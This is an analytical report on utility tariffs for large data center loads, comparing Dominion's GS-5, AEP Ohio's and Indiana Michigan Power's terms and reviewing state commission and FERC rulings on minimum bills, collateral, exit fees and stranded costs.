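The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission concluded from its own survey that large-load tariffs are the strongest tool now available against the cost of failed projects. Synapse's *Large Load Policy Guide* (2026), written for the same commission, lists contract term, aggregation, exit fees and collateral first among its best practices.

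None of these counts measures how much load is under such terms. *Large Load Tariff Whitepaper* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) modeled bills for a 25 MW data center under five tariffs from major data center markets in Virginia, Georgia, Illinois and Texas. Only one of the five had a minimum bill. Georgia Power's rate, its main option for large data centers for more than a decade, had a five-year contract and no charge for peak demand. Individual contracts can add terms that the standard rate lacks, but a data center that signed up a few years ago probably committed to much less than one signing today.

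### Three tariffs compared

The one tariff with a minimum bill is GS-5, which Dominion Energy will apply in Virginia from January 1, 2027. The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2025) sets out its terms. Two useful comparisons are AEP Ohio's data center tariff, Schedule DCT, in force since July 2025 (AEP Ohio, 2026), and the tariff of its sister company Indiana Michigan Power. Utility Dive reported that Indiana Michigan Power agreed its terms with consumer advocates, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that the state commission approved them with one change.

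| | AEP Ohio | Indiana Michigan Power | Dominion GS-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | Data centers above 25 MW | New or expanded loads of at least 70 MW | Loads of at least 25 MW that run at 75% or more of their peak on average |
| Several sites | Affiliates' new loads count together | 150 MW across a company also qualifies | Only contiguous sites count together |
| Load ramp | Up to 4 years | Up to 5 years | Up to 4 years |
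| Shortest contract | Ramp plus 8 years | 12 years, plus any ramp | 14 years, ramp included |
| Capacity cut without a fee | None in the initial term, but up to 25% can pass to another customer | Up to 20% after 5 years, on 42 months' notice | Up to 20%, on 36 months' notice |
| Leaving early | 36 months of minimum charges, from 5 years after the ramp | Exit fee, on similar notice | All remaining minimum charges |

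The Indiana terms come from reports on the settlement by Utility Dive and the Indianapolis Business Journal (*Indiana ratepayer advocates hail ‘landmark’ settlement with data centers, utility company*). Indiana's previous minimum was two years.

### Who has to sign

A size threshold keeps ordinary businesses out of 14-year contracts, but it also gives developers a reason to stay just below it. AEP Ohio blocks the simplest workaround by applying the tariff to all new facilities at one location if each is under 25 MW but their combined load is above it. It also adds up the new loads of affiliated companies across its territory to calculate their minimum charges. Because this rule, as written, depends on ownership, it would not combine the sites of a cloud company that leases from three unrelated landlords.

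Dominion's rule is looser. It combines contiguous sites but doesn't add together separate accounts, so two 20 MW buildings a few miles apart stay outside GS-5. GS-5 also has a 75% cutoff for load factor, which is average use divided by peak use, so a site that peaks at 1,000 MW and averages 740 MW misses it. Most data centers run steadily enough to fall under GS-5, but one designed to cut its use sharply when grid supply is tight might not.

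Ohio's tariff applies only to data centers, including portable ones that mine cryptocurrency, while the Indiana Michigan Power and Dominion tariffs cover any customer that meets their size requirements. The Berkeley Lab and Brattle researchers found that rules naming a type of customer were the only tariff element becoming less common, which they attributed to legislation and the need for rates that don't discriminate.

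The larger gap is that the rules exempt some customers based on when they signed or began service. In Ohio, a data center that signed an agreement before the tariff took effect keeps its old contract and collateral terms, with a minimum of 60% instead of 85%. Dominion's 14-year term and collateral requirements apply only to customers that sign and first take service in 2027 or later. Its minimum charges also apply to earlier customers, except those served since before 2016.

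### Study fees and site control

AEP Ohio charges $10,000 to study a request below 50 MW, $50,000 below 100 MW and $100,000 above that. A developer that doesn't pay within 45 days loses its place, according to AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff*, the utility's summary of the process. The fee for a 1,000 MW site is $100 per megawatt. The same developer could file with five utilities on those terms for $500,000, which is very little for a company planning a campus of that size.

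Site control is a stronger filter. A developer must own, lease or hold an option on the land before AEP Ohio will do a study, and must have an exclusive right to use a specific site before signing a contract. These rules remove requests that have no site, but not duplicate requests, because a developer can hold options in several places. The developer has to drop the duplicates after the utility finishes its study and sends out the contracts, since it then has 60 days to sign.

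Virginia handled this step separately. The commission told Dominion to file its queue rules for approval by February 2026 and suggested connecting projects faster if they could show they were ready.

### Contract length and load ramp

A data center campus fills up building by building, so a load ramp lets the developer's payments grow with the site instead of starting at full capacity. AEP Ohio limits how slowly they can grow by setting minimum levels of 50%, 65%, 80% and 90% of contract capacity in the first four years. Dominion requires steps of at least 20% of capacity a year.

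The ramp matters more than it seems to, because tariffs differ in whether they count it toward the contract term. In Ohio, a contract with the longest ramp lasts 12 years, eight of them at full capacity. In Indiana, the ramp is added to the 12-year term, so a contract can last 17 years. In Virginia, the ramp counts toward the 14-year term. If a site there adds 25% of its full capacity each year, as in an example from Feng and colleagues, it pays on 25%, 50% and 75% of its capacity in the first three years and on all of it for the next 11, which is equivalent to 12.5 years of full payments.

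If a customer's site never opens, AEP Ohio can bill the customer on its full contract capacity for every month of the initial term, without the discount for the ramp-up period. If the utility is late, the customer can ask the state commission to adjust the contract.

### The minimum bill

Large customers pay for the energy they use and also pay a demand charge, which depends on their highest use in a month. The minimum bill puts a floor under the demand charge. Under GS-5 the floor is 85% of contract capacity for distribution and transmission and 60% for generation:

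$$\text{minimum bill} = C \times (0.85\,p_D + 0.85\,p_T + 0.60\,p_G)$$

Here $C$ is contract capacity, and $p_D$, $p_T$ and $p_G$ are the yearly demand charges for distribution, transmission and generation. The floor is plausibly lower for generation because a utility can sell a power plant's output to someone else more easily than it can move a line.

Feng and colleagues put the combined GS-5 demand charge at $244 per kilowatt a year, against $140 under the older rate, and attribute the increase mainly to transmission and distribution. A demand of 1,000 MW therefore costs $244 million a year. The minimum bill is between 60% and 85% of this, or $146 million to $207 million. If transmission and distribution account for the whole increase, the minimum is at least $172 million.

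In the same model, a 1,000 MW site running normally at an 89% load factor would owe about $620 million a year, including energy charges and the other per-kilowatt-hour charges. A site that has gone dark therefore pays roughly a quarter to a third of what it would pay in operation. Part of the difference is the cost of fuel that the utility no longer has to buy.

The minimum bill also discourages developers from requesting more capacity than they need. Texas data centers peaked, on average, at 49.8% of the capacity they had requested. If a 1,000 MW customer peaked at the same share under GS-5, it would pay about $122 million a year for its actual demand and $25 million to $86 million more for capacity it never used.

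Ohio's minimum depends on size. With capacity in megawatts, it is

$$M(C) = \begin{cases} 15 + 0.85\,(C - 25) & 25 < C \le 75 \\ \min\{\,57.5 + (C - 75),\ 0.85\,C\,\} & C > 75 \end{cases}$$

AEP Ohio bills a customer for at least 60% of capacity just above 25 MW, 77% at 75 MW, and 85% from about 117 MW up, so a 1,000 MW site pays for at least 850 MW. If the customer's recent peak gives a higher figure, AEP Ohio uses that. Four affiliated sites of 60 MW each have a combined minimum of 204 MW, compared with 179 MW if AEP Ohio treated them separately.

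A developer could try to get around this by reserving less capacity than it plans to use. With the commission's approval, AEP Ohio may suspend service to a customer that exceeds its contract capacity by more than 1 MW. It also bars new data centers from pilot programs that let some older ones pay for transmission based on their demand during system peaks.

The floor may not cover the cost of new equipment, because it is a share of the utility's average rates and the new equipment may cost more than the average. In the earlier example, a $1 billion line cost $108 million in its first year. At that ratio, a minimum bill of $146 million to $207 million would support $1.4 billion to $1.9 billion of new investment. If Dominion also had to build a power plant for the site, the total investment would probably be higher, and a dark site's minimum payments wouldn't cover it. The hold-harmless clauses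 that the Berkeley Lab and Brattle researchers describe address this gap.

The minimum bill does even less to limit wholesale prices. Virginia's commission excluded the cost of buying capacity in PJM's market from the generation minimum. AEP Ohio's data centers can choose their own supplier, so the utility doesn't owe them any particular power plant, and its minimum mostly covers wires. But AEP Ohio includes them in the forecast it sends to PJM, and that forecast can raise capacity prices for everyone. Since August 2026, a data center that wants AEP Ohio's default supply must give 180 days' notice and pay for power bought separately for it. This keeps one large customer's sudden return from raising the default price that households pay.

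### Paying for construction

A minimum bill repays the utility over time, whereas a contribution in aid of construction pays for the equipment upfront and keeps it out of the rate base. If the developer in the earlier example had paid for its $1 billion line this way, closing the data center in year 8 would have left no stranded costs.

Tariffs mostly require contributions for equipment that serves one customer. AEP Ohio can require a contribution for customer-specific investment, but upgrades to the wider network, which often cost more, go into transmission rates. In Ohio, a letter of agreement covers the network during construction. The customer promises to reimburse the full buildout cost if it cancels, or delays by more than 12 months, before power is due to flow. When the project is complete, the minimum bill replaces that promise.

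The letter is important because speculative projects are more likely to be canceled before opening than to fail afterward. But it is only a promise, and a project company with an option on farmland and no tenant might not be able to pay for a substation.

### Collateral and parent guarantees

Collateral is supposed to deal with that. Dominion requires $1.5 million per megawatt, so the customer for the 1,000 MW site must post $1.5 billion. Strong credit can reduce this by up to 70%, to $450 million. Dominion releases one fourteenth of the collateral each year, which is $107 million without the reduction and $32 million with the full reduction. It accepts cash, letters of credit and third-party guarantees, and pays interest on the cash.

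Under Dominion's GS-5 rate, the collateral and the remaining minimum charges fall together after the ramp ends. For each year left on the contract, the customer posts $107 million of collateral against minimum charges of $146 million to $207 million, enough to cover 52% to 73% of what it owes. The largest credit-based reduction in collateral lowers that coverage to 16% to 22%, and Dominion relies on the customer's own finances for the rest.

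Ohio requires collateral equal to half of the minimum charges over the full contract. A customer is exempt if it passes the same two tests as in the failed Maryland bill, which are credit ratings of at least A− and A3 and cash above ten times the collateral requirement. A parent or affiliate that passes both tests can provide a guarantee in place of cash. The customer can also provide a letter of credit from an unaffiliated bank with the same ratings, but must keep renewing it. If it doesn't, AEP Ohio can draw the money immediately.

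The weak point of the collateral requirement is that it falls by one year's minimum charges for each year of on-time payment. On a 12-year contract with a four-year ramp, it starts at half the total minimum charges and reaches zero during the seventh year, leaving the last five years of charges unsecured. AEP Ohio can reassess a customer if its finances worsen or market conditions change, but the customer may be least able to raise the cash then.

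A parent guarantee makes a subsidiary's promise much more reliable, but in Ohio it has to cover only the collateral requirement, which is half the charges at first and less each year. As written, the cash test applies to each contract separately, so a company with five sites could apparently count the same cash five times. The parent also sets no money aside. A guarantee from one of the largest cloud companies is probably as safe as any asset a utility owns, but one from a company that depends on AI revenue would lose value in the same slump that emptied the data center.

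Indiana Michigan Power (2026) asked its commission to require large customers to provide their collateral within ten business days of signing or of an annual request. Its tariff had set no such deadline.

### If the site closes early

The GS-5 exit fee is the sum of the minimum charges left in the contract. If the customer closes at the end of year $t$, it owes

$$\text{exit fee}_t = \sum_{y=t+1}^{14} \text{minimum bill}_y$$

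For the 1,000 MW site with the 25% ramp, this gives the following.

| | At signing | Closes after year 3 | Closes after year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum charges still owed | $1.83–2.59 billion | $1.61–2.28 billion | $0.88–1.24 billion |
| Collateral held, no reduction | $1.50 billion | $1.18 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Collateral held, 70% reduction | $0.45 billion | $0.35 billion | $0.19 billion |

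The amount of collateral matters if the customer closes because of bankruptcy. If a customer with no credit reduction fails after year 3, Dominion keeps the $1.18 billion in collateral and has to pursue the remaining $0.4 billion to $1.1 billion in bankruptcy court alongside other creditors. A solvent customer with a large credit reduction would owe up to $2.28 billion, most of it unsecured, but would presumably pay.

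The commission did not rule on how to treat exit fee revenue in future rate cases, and told Dominion to report any payments and propose a treatment. If Dominion uses the money to write down the stranded equipment, other customers, including households, are protected. If it instead counts the fee as ordinary income in the year it arrives, the equipment stays in the rate base and customers keep paying for it.

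Ohio's exit fee saves nothing for a customer with the shortest contract, although it looks much cheaper at 36 months of minimum charges. A customer can use it only after the fifth year following the ramp, and the shortest contract ends three years later, so the fee equals what the customer would have owed anyway. Only a customer with a longer contract would save money.

### Giving capacity back

Developers misjudge how much power they will need, and a tariff that held them to every megawatt would encourage them to keep capacity that another customer could use. GS-5 lets a customer cut its contract capacity by 20% at no cost, and by another 30% if a different customer takes over that share. Each cut requires 36 months' notice. The 1,000 MW site could drop to 800 MW for free, and then to 500 MW if another customer took over the 300 MW.

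The free cut weakens the commitment from the start, because the order sets no earliest date for giving notice. A developer that gave notice on the day it signed would pay minimum charges on 800 MW instead of 1,000 MW from year 4, reducing its total minimum charges by between $322 million and $456 million. If Dominion had built for 1,000 MW and no new customer arrived, Dominion's other customers would bear the cost of the remaining 200 MW. Indiana Michigan Power's version makes customers wait five years and give 42 months' notice.

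A customer may ask AEP Ohio to reassign up to 25% of its capacity to another data center. AEP Ohio agrees only if the new customer signs its own contract, posts collateral and pays for any equipment that the transfer requires. If the transfer would still strand equipment, the original customer pays for it. Both companies must also state in writing that no money changed hands beyond these costs. Much of the value of a place in a queue comes from the chance to resell it, and without this last condition a developer could reserve capacity early and sell it at a profit when the queue got long.

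### A 14-year contract and a 40-year line

As the 15-year example showed, a customer can pay every bill and still leave most of a line's cost unrecovered when it leaves. The table shows how much of the cost of a $1 billion asset remains unrecovered under straight-line depreciation, for asset lives of 30 and 40 years. The last row uses a contract term from the Maryland bill, which would have required 20 years after a ramp of up to four years.

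| Contract | 30-year asset | 40-year asset |
|---|---|---|
| 12 years (Ohio, with the longest ramp) | $600 million | $700 million |
| 14 years (Dominion GS-5) | $533 million | $650 million |
| 17 years (Indiana, with the longest ramp) | $433 million | $575 million |
| 24 years (Maryland bill) | $200 million | $400 million |

If the GS-5 customer breaks its contract after year 8, it owes at least $880 million, and $800 million of the 40-year line's cost is left to recover. If it completes the contract and leaves after year 14, it owes nothing, and $650 million is left. The exit fee also has to cover the generation built for the site, so not all of it would go toward the line. Even so, other customers could easily be better off if the customer breaks the contract than if it completes it.

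After the initial term, GS-5's minimum charges continue only as long as the customer takes service, and the customer is not obliged to stay. AEP Ohio requires three years' notice from a customer leaving after its own initial term, which gives the utility some time to find a replacement.

Contracts may not need to last 40 years, because a site with a large grid connection is valuable and another data center may want it. Developers would probably refuse a 40-year commitment or ask for lower rates in return. The utility could instead depreciate equipment built for one customer over the length of the contract. On a 14-year schedule, the customer's first-year charge for the $1 billion line would rise about 43%, from $108 million to $154 million, and the balance would be zero when the contract ended. None of the three tariffs requires this, so they rely on data centers still wanting the same power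 in the same places after year 12 or 14 to cover the remaining cost.

### Agreed before the money is spent

The 1990s charges came after utilities had built the plants, so FERC's formula depended on how long the utility could have expected to keep the customer, which no contract stated. Under GS-5, that period is 14 years minus the years already served. The Nevada companies argued over forecasts of power prices, but a GS-5 customer can calculate its exit fee on the day it signs, apart from later changes in rates.

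GS-5's formula is simpler than FERC's but cruder. FERC subtracted the market value of the power that the departing customer no longer took, while GS-5 charges the full minimum and gives credit only if another customer takes over the capacity. If demand for power is strong, Dominion may find such a customer quickly, and the departing customer has a strong incentive to help.

More importantly, a contract signed in advance can stop a bad investment, whereas a stranded cost charge in 1996 could only divide up a loss that had already happened. If a developer won't post $1.5 billion today, the utility has reason to doubt the project before it orders a transformer. Virginia's commission applied the same idea to Dominion's rates when it rejected the utility's full forecast of data center spending and accepted one based on signed service agreements and on construction letters that were signed or pending.

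The line between the two periods is less clear for power plants, which take so long to build that a utility starts some of them based on a forecast. This is why Virginia's commission applied the generation minimum even to new customers that buy their power from another supplier, reasoning that Dominion must plan for them because they could return to it for power. In *Cajun*, the D.C. Circuit had worried about a similar charge for generation that customers no longer bought. Unlike those customers, a GS-5 customer knows about the charge before it signs, but if it buys its power elsewhere, it still pays Dominion for generation.

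Terms signed in advance can still be voided or changed. The 88 utilities in the Pacific Northwest signed their take-or-pay contracts in advance, and a court still found that Washington State's public utilities had lacked the authority to sign. Approval by a state commission makes that outcome much less likely, but commissions can change what they have approved. The Ohio commission can change AEP Ohio's rates and rules by order, and the 85% minimum bill is calculated at each year's rates. Ohio calculates collateral from the rates in force when the customer provides it, so if rates rise sharply over the 12 years, the collateral will cover less than half of the payments that remained at signing.

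## Rulings by state commissions and FERC

Data center companies signed some of these tariffs and opposed others, mostly because of which customers the tariffs covered. Regulators' responses to their objections show how much risk a commission can make developers bear.

### Ohio's moratorium

In March 2023 AEP Ohio stopped signing service agreements with new data centers in the Columbus area and put them in a first-come, first-served queue. In May 2024 it asked the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) to approve the data center tariff, and PUCO ruled on July 9, 2025. Walmart (2025), a party to the case, later filed the full order with Florida's regulators.

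Central Ohio's peak demand was about 4,000 MW, of which data centers used 600 MW. AEP Ohio had already signed contracts for another 4,400 MW by 2030, 4,000 MW of it for data centers. More than 50 customers had asked for a further 30,000 MW at about 90 sites. The area imports its power, and the utility's planners expected it to need three new 765-kilovolt lines, the highest voltage used in the United States, when demand reached 14,500 MW. The signed contracts and a fifth of the requested 30,000 MW would have been enough to reach that level.

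Opponents called the moratorium illegal because an Ohio utility must meet the reasonable needs of customers in its territory and give them "physically adequate" service. In a 2006 case about the aluminum producer Ormet, PUCO had interpreted "physically adequate" to mean that the power must be reliable and sufficient for the customer's load. Google complained that AEP Ohio had waited more than a year to tell the commission about the moratorium and had applied it only to data centers. Sidecat, a Meta subsidiary, objected that the only study the utility produced was a one-page summary of three scenarios. Competing power suppliers pointed out that in the month the moratorium began, AEP Ohio had filed a long-term forecast showing almost no growth. The utility replied that it had kept speculative load out of its forecasts.

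AEP Ohio argued that its duty to serve had limits. An internal study in the summer of 2023 had found that adding load without new lines could cause blackouts for existing customers. The utility also cited a 1925 US Supreme Court decision about a New York gas company, which it read as barring a commission from ordering a utility to extend its system without adequate compensation.

PUCO accepted the moratorium as a temporary measure and ordered AEP Ohio to lift it when the tariff took effect. The commissioners were "unconcerned" that the utility had not studied the problem during the pause, because they thought AEP Ohio obviously knew of the constraint. That was generous to AEP Ohio, and they did not say how long a utility with no tariff case pending could refuse customers. For 28 months, new data centers in central Ohio could not get a contract. For a company that needed a site there in 2024,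 the moratorium was probably a bigger obstacle than anything in the tariff.

### Two rival settlements

In October 2024, two groups of parties filed separate settlements. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Sidecat signed one on October 10, along with the Data Center Coalition (their trade group), a manufacturers' group and several power suppliers (PUCO, 2025). AEP Ohio signed the other on October 23 with PUCO's staff, the state consumers' counsel, Walmart, a group of large industrial customers and an advocate for low-income households (PUCO, 2025).

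| | Technology companies' settlement | AEP Ohio's settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | Any new load above 50 MW where AEP Ohio proves that the transmission system is short of capacity | Data centers above 25 MW |
| Minimum capacity in first year of ramp | 30% | 50% |
| Highest minimum bill | 75% to 85% of contract capacity, lower for longer contracts | 85% of contract capacity |
| Leaving early | One year's charges after year 5, or nothing after year 7 or 9, depending on the contract | Three years' minimum charges, from five years after the ramp |
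| Capacity that can pass to another customer | Up to 50% | Up to 25% |
| If the grid connection is late | No minimum charges until power is available | Customer can ask PUCO to adjust the contract term |

The technology companies proposed longer contracts than AEP Ohio did, but those contracts committed customers to less. A customer could have signed for up to 14 years and left after year 7 without paying an exit fee. The 14-year contract would also have had a lower minimum bill.

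PUCO approves a settlement if it meets three conditions: knowledgeable parties bargained seriously over it, the package as a whole benefits customers and the public, and it violates no important regulatory principle. The commissioners found that both settlements met the first condition. They held that no party has a veto, so AEP Ohio's version didn't need a data center company's signature. They found that only AEP Ohio's version met the other two conditions.

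The commissioners were mostly concerned that data centers would overestimate their load. AEP Ohio must make a customer's full contracted load available, and under its old rate a data center risked little by asking for too much. PUCO's staff thought the technology companies' terms would let developers keep overestimating without much financial consequence. The commissioners also worried that letting customers transfer half of their capacity would create an illegal secondary market. They cited the coalition's concession that the two versions differed only in degree as evidence that AEP Ohio's terms were less onerous than its opponents claimed.

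The parties also disagreed about whether AEP Ohio should have to prove a grid constraint at each site. The technology companies argued that a data center using spare capacity on existing lines shouldn't face the same terms as one that needs new lines. AEP Ohio replied that a problem in one part of a grid often spreads to others. The industrial customers added that a developer would have nowhere to dispute the proof, since PJM plans the high-voltage grid under FERC's authority. PUCO agreed that the grid is interconnected. The tariff sets the same minimums everywhere, although AEP Ohio's own planning witness had accepted that a customer needs less new construction where lines have spare capacity.

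The technology companies also warned that strict terms would drive investment away. Amazon said it planned to invest another $7.8 billion in Ohio by 2030. In response to concerns like these, PUCO made one change, allowing a data center's financial sponsor to post the collateral if the sponsor also signs the contract. *Data centers, not Ohioans, to pay grid upgrade costs* (Zuckerman, 2025) described the ruling as a win for the utility's parent, American Electric Power.

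### Is a data center different from a factory?

The main legal objection was that AEP Ohio's version covered only data centers. Ohio law bars a utility from charging customers differently for the same service under substantially the same circumstances, and the technology companies argued that a large data center and an equally large factory take the same service. In 1979 the Ohio Supreme Court had required a utility that treats such customers differently to show "actual and measurable differences". The companies argued that AEP Ohio had measured neither the cost nor the risk of serving data centers. The coalition said that its witness had produced the only quantitative analysis in the case, and that it showed the minimum charges were far above what was needed to pay for the new lines. The opponents said that if the problem is the size of new loads, the tariff should apply to every load of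 that size.

PUCO replied that Ohio law forbids only discrimination that lacks a reasonable basis. A reasonable basis is easier to show than a measured difference. The commissioners gave several reasons for treating data centers differently, some stronger than others.

One reason the commissioners gave for treating data centers separately was that they run near full capacity day and night and can't move their use to off-peak hours. The companies said they could cut back at peak times, but the commissioners answered that AEP Ohio would still have to build for their full load. Some factories also run around the clock, so this doesn't distinguish data centers very well. Another reason was that some facilities are portable and can leave. That supports strict terms for a cryptocurrency miner, but it applies little to a permanent campus that costs billions of dollars.

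The best reason for treating data centers differently was that they could all get into trouble at the same time. About 4,000 MW of the 4,400 MW under contract depended on one industry. The commissioners mentioned efficiency breakthroughs and market changes as possible causes of a downturn. If a car plant closes, other industries may still be growing, but a slump in demand for computing would hit most data centers and the companies most likely to take over their power connections. AEP Ohio did not quantify this risk, but the risk distinguishes data centers from a mixed group of factories and directly affects how much cost could be stranded.

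PUCO accepted the industrial customers' narrower argument that data centers pay the same rates under the new tariff as under the old one. A data center that forecasts accurately and uses what it reserved pays the same bill, so the tariff costs more only for customers that overestimate their demand or leave.

PUCO also cited Wyoming, which created separate terms for cryptocurrency miners in 2019, and Idaho and Arkansas, which did so in 2022. These were useful precedents for singling out an industry, though cryptocurrency mining operations are much easier to move than a large AI campus.

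The order was weaker on the size of the problem. In one passage the commissioners treated the 30,000 MW as demand that would reach the grid by 2030, although AEP Ohio had conceded that this demand was uncertain and said the whole point of the case was to find out how much of it was real.

### The appeal and the separate auctions

In September 2025, PUCO refused to reconsider the tariff. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the manufacturers had all asked it to, according to News 5 Cleveland. The manufacturers argued that the tariff rested on "overstated speculative load forecasts" (Ohio Manufacturers' Association, *OMA Energy Group to Appeal Discriminatory PUCO Decision to Ohio Supreme Court*, 2025). Two months later, they appealed to the Ohio Supreme Court.

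The manufacturers were concerned that a utility allowed to single out data centers could single out another industry next, even though the tariff exempts factories and the settlement they had signed would have covered some of them. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *OMA Takes PUCO to Ohio Supreme Court Over Discriminatory Energy Tariff* (2025) warned that regulators could use the ruling "to hammer manufacturers". Scioto Post's *Battle at the Supreme Court* (2026) reported that the state consumers' counsel filed its brief defending the tariff on March 24, 2026. A loss for PUCO wouldn't necessarily end tariffs of this kind in Ohio, since AEP Ohio could propose similar terms for every large customer.

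PUCO put off deciding whether data centers should have separate auctions for default service, the power that a utility buys at auction for customers who don't choose a supplier. The winning suppliers have to serve everyone on default service, including any data center that returns to it when market prices rise. The power company Constellation argued that suppliers add a premium for this risk and that every default customer pays it. AEP Ohio had proposed separate auctions but withdrew the idea. In July 2025 the commissioners said that any such change should cover all of Ohio's electric utilities together.

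On August 5, 2026, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) changed how AEP Ohio, but no other utility, buys power for data centers. Once a data center gives its 180 days' notice, AEP Ohio buys power for it through a separate auction or on the spot market and charges it the full cost (PUCO, 2026).

### Indiana and Georgia

Indiana's commission approved Indiana Michigan Power's tariff in February 2025, five months before the Ohio ruling. The utility has the same parent company as AEP Ohio and had a similar problem, but it settled with every party. Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed the settlement, although its minimum contract term, excluding any ramp-up period, is four years longer than Ohio's.

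The technology companies cited Indiana in the Ohio case as proof that a utility could protect itself without singling out data centers. AEP Ohio replied that the two states aren't comparable because an Indiana utility owns power plants and can sell surplus power to offset its losses, while AEP Ohio would be left with transmission lines that it can't resell. It also said that central Ohio was the only part of its parent's territory with constraints that required more than local upgrades.

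The companies accepted a longer contract in Indiana than the one they opposed in Ohio. This suggests that they cared a lot about being treated like other large customers, though other terms also differed. Nobody contested the Indiana settlement, so the case didn't test the discrimination argument.

Georgia's approach gives the utility more discretion. In January 2025 the state commission let Georgia Power use minimum bills and longer contracts for new customers above 100 MW. It ordered the utility to use that discretion to protect existing customers from any cost of adding the new ones, and to file each complete contract within 30 days of signing. Georgia Power can fit the terms to each customer, but existing customers' protection depends on how well it negotiates and how closely the commission's staff read the contracts.

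### Virginia's transmission costs

Virginia's commission approved GS-5 in November 2025. GS-5 applies to customers based on their size and steady use, so the commission didn't have to say that a data center differs from a factory with the same demand.

Eight months later the commission took up the cost of substations that Dominion had built for individual data centers, which the minimum bill doesn't fully address. Other customers were sharing that cost. The issue arose in Dominion's annual filing to adjust the charge that recovers its transmission costs, a case that is usually routine. *Virginia to offload more grid costs onto data centers* (Aton, 2026) reported that consumer advocates, environmental groups and the governor's administration pressed the commission to charge data centers for the equipment that connects them.

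Dominion and the technology companies argued that the commission should give GS-5 time to work first. Amazon proposed giving developers the right, but not the obligation, to pay for their own infrastructure in return for a faster connection. The commission's version doesn't promise a faster connection.

In a July 31, 2026 ruling, the commission told Dominion to change its line-extension policy so that the utility could require a contribution in aid of construction for "direct connect" facilities, which are the substations and lines between a data center and the main transmission system. The contribution covers the costs that the customer's transmission charges wouldn't recover.

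Suppose a substation costs $100 million and Dominion expects to recover $60 million through the customer's transmission charges. The developer pays the other $40 million upfront. If the data center closes early, the $40 million has already been paid, but recovering the unpaid part of the $60 million still depends on the exit fee and the collateral. The ruling therefore only reduces the amount at risk.

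Larger costs are still unsettled. The commission said it might later add the cost of regional transmission projects to the contribution, or spread it across all GS-5 customers, but that this needed "a more deliberate approach". The Piedmont Environmental Council, which took part in the case, noted that the ruling does not address the gas plants Dominion wants to build.

### Texas and North Carolina

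The Public Utility Commission of Texas, by contrast, softened the standards for connecting large loads that it had proposed in March 2026 before adopting them on September 18. DiGangi (2026) reported in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* that the final version dropped a nonrefundable connection fee and gave projects more time to start drawing power.

A nonrefundable fee deters speculative developers more than a refundable deposit does. A developer that borrows $10 million at 8% for a refundable deposit and withdraws after a year loses $800,000, while a nonrefundable fee of the same size would cost it the whole $10 million. Longer deadlines also let slow projects hold their places in the queue for longer. The month before, Governor Greg Abbott had ordered a pause on all new data center connections while the state audited its queue.

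In September 2026, North Carolina's commission avoided a possible stranded cost by rejecting Duke Energy's request to build a gas turbine plant, citing the plant's "staggering" cost and uncertain need. Duke had committed to the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a White House initiative on data center power costs, but the commission noted that the company hadn't shown to what extent the plant was meant to serve data centers (DiGangi, 2026, *North Carolina regulators deny Duke Energy gas turbine request over ‘staggering’ cost*). Rejecting a plant protects customers from paying for an unneeded one better than an exit fee does, but if the demand turns out to be real, data centers may have to wait longer for power.

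### FERC and the data center next to a power plant

Some developers want to connect a data center directly to a power plant, an arrangement called co-location. The site may need much less power from the grid, so the utility has less to build and lower potential stranded costs. But most such sites still want the grid as a backup when the plant is down. If a site pays no transmission charges because it rarely draws grid power, other customers pay for the lines that provide its backup.

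In early 2025, FERC questioned PJM's rules for large loads co-located with power plants, and in December 2025 it ordered PJM to adopt clear ones. The order provided for customers that can accept limits, in some circumstances, on how much they draw from the grid. Commissioner David Rosner wrote in a concurrence that if a new large load wants to connect directly to a power plant and can lower grid costs by doing so, "we should let it" (Mondaq's *FERC clears the way for co-location*). FERC issued a further order in June 2026 after parties asked it to reconsider, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026).

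### The June 2026 orders

The larger federal case began in October 2025, when the energy secretary directed FERC to start a rulemaking on connecting large loads to the transmission system. The department wanted FERC to standardize the process, according to the law firm Balch & Bingham (2026). The proposal drew more than 3,500 pages of comments, according to Troutman Energy Report.

On June 18, 2026, FERC issued orders to the six regional grid operators instead of a national rule. Sorg and Paullin (2026) reported in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that this stopped short of what the Trump administration had wanted but kept the operators on a "short leash". Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed to act (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

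In its order to PJM, FERC (2026) suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site with a peak of at least 50 MW, among other conditions. Like Indiana's definition, this one is based on size and doesn't single out data centers.

One part of the orders concerns agreements in which a large customer commits to cover a transmission owner's costs. Commissioner Lindsay See described these agreements as an important step against the risk of stranded costs. The orders also require transmission owners to consider technologies that may get more out of the existing grid before they choose traditional upgrades (See (2026), in *Commissioner See’s Remarks*). A cheaper upgrade reduces the costs that could be stranded and might also connect the customer sooner.

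FERC later gave the operators until mid-November 2026 to respond. Meanwhile, individual disputes were reaching FERC. Howland (2026) reported in August that Microsoft was contesting the terms for serving a planned data center in Wisconsin, and that the developer PowerHouse Hillwood had accused ComEd, the Chicago utility, of using its monopoly to block a project in Illinois. Both cases show that disputes over contract terms can hold up a developer that already has money and a site.

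### Approvals and rejections

FERC has rejected several proposals because they intruded on state authority or treated customers unfairly. In 2024 it rejected special rates that Basin Electric, a power cooperative, had proposed for cryptocurrency miners. In Ohio, the technology companies cited that decision because FERC had applied a standard similar to the "actual and measurable differences" test. In October 2025 FERC rejected a large-load tariff from Tri-State, a cooperative that sells wholesale power to local utilities in Colorado and neighboring states, because the terms extended to retail service, which states regulate.

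On October 9, 2026, FERC rejected most of PJM's curtailment plan, which intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared to be discriminatory, Howland reported. The same day, FERC approved Duke Energy Carolinas' terms for large loads that use its transmission system. The terms aim to protect other customers from the cost of connecting those loads.

Rosner supported the Duke terms as "meaningful, if imperfect, new protections", but said that consumer protections were "inadequate across the country" and that FERC might have to do more (Howland (2026), in *FERC approves Duke large load transmission rules despite cost-shift concerns*). His colleague Judy Chang had raised a related point in a concurrence in an earlier Duke case. She wrote that if Duke and a customer called Lockhart later wanted a different transmission price, they would have to show that it reflected Lockhart's continued use of the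 system and protected other customers (FERC, 2025).

These decisions leave room for contract terms that cover a large customer's costs. FERC has been much less willing to let a grid operator or wholesale supplier decide how retail customers get service.

### What a commission cannot do

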